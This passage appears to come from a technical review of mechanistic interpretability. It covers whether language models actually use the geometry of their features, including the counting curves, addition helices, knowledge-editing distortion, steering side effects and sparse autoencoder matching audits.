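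### Comparing the arrangement with co-activation

For a network whose history is unknown, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of its features matches which features are active together. A match would point to correlated features in superposition, while a clear shape without a match would point to value-coding features learned for the network's task.

Direct co-activation is too narrow a comparison. The months still formed a circle after the month–month counts were deleted from the table. A researcher who compared only direct co-activation would wrongly attribute that circle to computation, because the comparison leaves out words that the months have in common.

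Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that memorised the connections of a graph (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025). The networks were trained only on pairs of directly connected points, yet their learned vectors reflected distances of several steps between points that never appeared together. This happened even when no task required those distances and the networks had enough room to store the connections as a lookup table. In a simpler model, they traced the effect to training's tendency to favour the graph's leading eigenvectors, but they leave open why it occurs in transformers. The geometry can therefore extend beyond the observed pairs without serving any computation. A better version of the test would compare the geometry with the leading eigenvectors of the whole co-occurrence table.

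A match is also ambiguous, because either cause could produce the same arrangement. December and January often appear together in text, and they are also consecutive when counting months. The circle in GPT-2 probably comes more from text statistics than from computation, since the model could hardly do calendar arithmetic. That argument doesn't apply to a model that does the arithmetic well.

Even a circle that comes entirely from text statistics may become useful. Once the months lie in order, later layers can learn to read and rotate their positions, just as they can with a circle that developed for that purpose. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation of word vectors may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". Karkada and colleagues also trace the shapes to statistics, but consider the shapes important because models use them in later computation.

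## Whether models use the geometry

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and measure the effect on the output. Knowing whether the pattern comes from text statistics or from computation isn't enough.

### Patterns that later layers never read

A linear probe and the later layers each apply their own weights to an activation, so a probe can pick up a direction that no later layer uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the topic of a text and one for its length. If every later weight on the length coordinate is zero, a probe can still recover the length perfectly, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

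How accurately a probe recovers information from a vector can differ from how much the model uses that vector. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the predictions, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

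A feature can also align closely with a probe's direction without having much effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a probe's whole direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe changed it on only 6.8%. Removing another set of 16, chosen for being both aligned and active, had about two thirds of the full effect, even though it changed the probe's reading less.

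Whether a model uses the geometry also depends on the layer and the prompt. According to *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), the angles between activations come to match the similarity of next-word predictions only in later layers, where interventions on them can control the predicted word. *Context Is King* (2026) finds that models use a stored map of relations between concepts, but when the prompt contradicts that map, a map that follows the prompt affects the output instead. A pattern measured in neutral prompts may therefore have no effect on the output in others.

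### What a causal test has to change

In a good causal test, researchers predict how a change to the geometry will affect the output, make that change, and compare the result with that of an equally large change that should not have the same effect. Without a specific prediction, any damage to the model could count as success. The comparison is needed because a large enough change in almost any direction disrupts a network, so the effect could come from the size of the change alone.

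The conclusion also depends on what the researcher changes. Removing the plane that contains a circle of months can show that the model needs something in that plane, as the ablations in modular addition did. Moving an activation from one month to another, as in the calendar interventions, shows that the position matters. But a model could still treat the 12 positions as separate labels, without using the fact that January is next to February. The intervention on "animal" and "mammal" depended on an angle, but only at the model's last step, where inner products determine the word probabilities by definition. To show that angles matter earlier, researchers have to change them or find a component that computes with them.

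### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a component in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied text with a fixed line width, where the model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters are in the current line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word will be.

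Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Averages for neighbouring counts have high cosines with each other. As the distance between counts grows, the cosines become negative and then positive again, a pattern called ringing. The paper shows that ringing arises when many vectors, each meant to resemble only its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. Some similarities in the Gram matrix therefore reflect the order of the counts, while others come from this crowding.

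The comparison between count and line width happens in the model's attention heads. A head multiplies the vectors at two positions by its own weight matrices, and the inner product of the results determines how much one position draws on the other. A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. Suppose count i lies at angle iθ on a circle and width k lies at angle kθ. If the head rotates the count by εθ, the inner product is

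cos((i + ε − k)θ),

which is largest when k = i + ε, so that ε characters remain. If each quantity were a single number, the inner product would be proportional to i·k, which grows with both numbers and cannot pick out a particular difference.

In the model's activation space, cosines between the probe directions for count and width reached only about 0.25, and the closest matches were between equal numbers. After one head's weights transformed the directions, the highest cosines were close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost none of this pattern. The model uses several heads with different offsets because a single head would respond similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remained. The ringing also appears in these inner products, but the softmax, which turns a head's scores into weights that add up to 1, keeps it from doing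 much harm.

The model therefore computes with the overlap that the head creates, rather than the cosine of 0.25 in activation space. The head's inner product also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, since any invertible change to the activation space cancels out if the head's weights change to match.

Near the end of the model, orthogonality is useful instead. The model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. A boundary derived from average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

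Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace from one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. They also replaced the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions move or remove positions on the curve but don't bend it. The evidence that the angles matter comes from the heads' weights, because bending the curve without changing those weights would change the inner products.

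Some of the heads respond to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes, so the researchers also predicted that inserting it into a prompt would disrupt the line break. It did, and most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. This supports their account of the heads more than their account of the curve.

### A helix for adding numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine terms: a itself, and

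cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This shape is a generalised helix. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with T = 10, while the term a and the circle with T = 100 distinguish 7 from 17.

To test it, they gave the model a sum with a different first number, inserted a vector for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J.

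| Vector inserted | a + b | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix with nine terms | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The nine principal components are a demanding comparison because no other nine dimensions keep more of the variance. The helix still had more effect on addition, so it seems to capture what the model uses for that task better than the principal components do. The principal components did better on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and solving x − a = 0, so the model probably uses other structure for those tasks.

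The helix still outperformed the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, which shows that the formula cannot fit just any arrangement. But this is a weak test, because a shuffled fit would capture only about 8% of the variance among 100 numbers by chance. The control also doesn't show that the model would fail if its numbers were arranged differently and its later weights adapted.

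Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much harm as removing the whole activation. Unlike the counting study, this test had no comparison with a random subspace of equal size.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. MLP layers, which process each position separately, then build a helix for a + b in layers 14 to 18. Later MLP layers turn this helix into an answer. Inserting the fitted vectors at these stages preserved much of the model's performance. The researchers suspect that the model adds angles with the same trigonometric identities as the modular-addition network, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods.

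GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the geometry. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 fall at the same point on the circles with T = 2, 5 and 10, so a model that reads a helix imprecisely should confuse them. But a model that handled tens and units separately could make the same mistakes.

### Breaking a ring of facts

Moving an activation along a shape leaves the shape intact, but knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to insert a new fact, can damage it. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such damage accompanies lost performance.

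A two-layer transformer was trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities, arranged in three unrelated rings. A typical fact names the entity two steps clockwise from another in the first ring. The model recalled 94–99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and could also combine relations in ways it had not seen in training. Its activations formed rings in the correct order.

The researchers then edited one fact at a time. They measured the distortion as

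R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where D and D′ are tables of the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. The table shows the results for false facts that moved an entity's neighbour by one to four steps. It covers a ring that the editing method was supposed to leave unchanged.

| Steps moved | Mean distortion score | Change in recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 |
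| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 |

Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, the distortion was closely related to the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905).

The damage thus increases with the loss, but a common cause could explain both. Moving a neighbour further may require a larger change to the weights, which would both distort the ring and harm other computations. Testing a random weight change of equal size would help separate these effects. R also increases if an edit stretches all the distances equally, even though the ring keeps its shape. Nishi and colleagues call the evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim a formal proof.

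Editing facts about the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct produced a similar pattern. Larger edits broke up the circle of months more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test. Few questions on such a test should depend on the calendar, which suggests that the edits also damaged other parts of the model. The broken circle may be more a result of this damage than its cause.

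### Overlap and the side effects of steering

If a model uses the overlap between features, steering one feature should affect others that overlap with it. Suppose features f and g have directions of length 1, and the cosine between them is c. Adding α times the direction of f moves the activation by αc along the direction of g. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues on this basis that features with many close neighbours need less steering to change a behaviour, provided the neighbours also promote that behaviour.

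The shift along g is a matter of arithmetic, but its effect depends on the later layers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature j as

α · sⱼ·d_f,

where d_f is the steering direction and sⱼ is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises feature j fastest. The cosine between two feature directions predicts the side effect only to the extent that sⱼ lines up with feature j's own direction.

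The clearest positive result comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The higher the cosine between two axes, the more strongly people's ratings on them correlated in a survey where 1,750 people rated 360 words. They then steered each word along one axis and asked the model which end of another axis it associated with the word. They steered only the word being rated, so the steering could not directly push the model towards an answer.

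In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, side effects were larger for axes with higher cosines, and their direction matched the sign of the cosine. Results for two Qwen3 models were similar. Side effects in the 70B model were roughly ten times smaller, but so were the effects on the steered axis. If researchers removed the part of "beautiful" that lies along "soft" and steering with the remainder no longer affected softness, the overlap would be the likely cause of that side effect. Kozlowski and Boutyline do not report this test, so a third factor, such as a general sense of good and bad, could explain part of the relationship.

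For broader behaviours, cosines predict much less. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or initiative, and had another language model score the responses on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours had a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depended on the direction used.

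The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects on held-out behaviours, and the best of five other similarity measures explained 23%. The cosine is the same whichever of two behaviours is steered, so it cannot explain why their effects on each other differ. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects were significant, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. Similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict which interventions would increase refusals.

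The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Kozlowski and Boutyline measured a choice between two words on an axis built from such words, whereas Ong and colleagues scored whole responses. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects they measured. A side effect on response style may have little to do with the overlap between two particular behaviours.

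Geometry was more useful when Ong and colleagues took the later layers into account. They used ordinary text, without steering, to learn how directions change between the steered layer and a later one. If a matrix M describes this change, vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i and pⱼ is a later probe for behaviour j, the predicted effect of i on j is proportional to

pⱼ·(M vᵢ).

Swapping i and j can change the sign. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases it flagged. As in the counting heads, the relevant overlap is between the vectors after the model's weights have transformed them.

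Duan's results for individual SAE features also vary by model. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how many later features changed and how consistently the output changed. Crowding among decoder directions was the strongest predictor in GPT-2 small, but not in Pythia-70M, where a feature's direct effect on the output best predicted the changes in other features. In Gemma 2 2B, all the predictors were weaker.

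Finding the same geometry in many models does not show that the models use it either. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the vectors for about 1,000 words moved when a prompt emphasised, for example, the feelings or typical situations that a word evokes. No single direction explained more than 15% of the variance in these movements. Similarities between movements in one model helped predict how held-out words moved in other models, and shuffling the similarities made the predictions worse. But the shuffling affected only the researchers' predictions. They did not steer the models or measure any change in the models' output.

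### Matched directions that have no effect

Steering and monitoring with SAEs depend on finding entries that represent the right features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests this in a toy model with known feature directions, which represents 22 features in eight dimensions. The paper matches each feature to the SAE entry with the largest absolute cosine similarity to its true direction, then removes that entry's contribution while the feature is active.

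In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched entries were inert. They never activated when their feature was present, so removing them changed nothing. The 17 are 77% of all the matches, most of which fell below a cosine threshold of 0.90, although the paper's abstract gives the 77% as a share of the features that passed that threshold. When the author retrained the SAEs with stricter controls on randomness, 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold were inert in the poorly trained SAE, as were 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Both inert matches in the well-trained SAE had cosines of at least 0.9997.

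Antipodal pairs explain these near-perfect matches. The toy model represents features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the good SAE has one entry for the line they share. The entry activates for feature 1 but cannot activate for feature 8, because its strength cannot be negative. The audit ignores the sign of the cosine, so the entry counts as a match for both features. Counting only positive cosines would have excluded these cases. In the poor SAE, competition between entries was another cause.

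An inert entry can be useless for detecting a feature but still effective for producing it through steering. Pushing the shared entry in the negative direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

The failure rates in the toy model may not carry over to language models. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, fewer features may have to point in exactly opposite directions, and the true features are unknown. The same paper tried the audit on one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never activated. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. One entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so some of the estimated concept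 directions may be unreliable.
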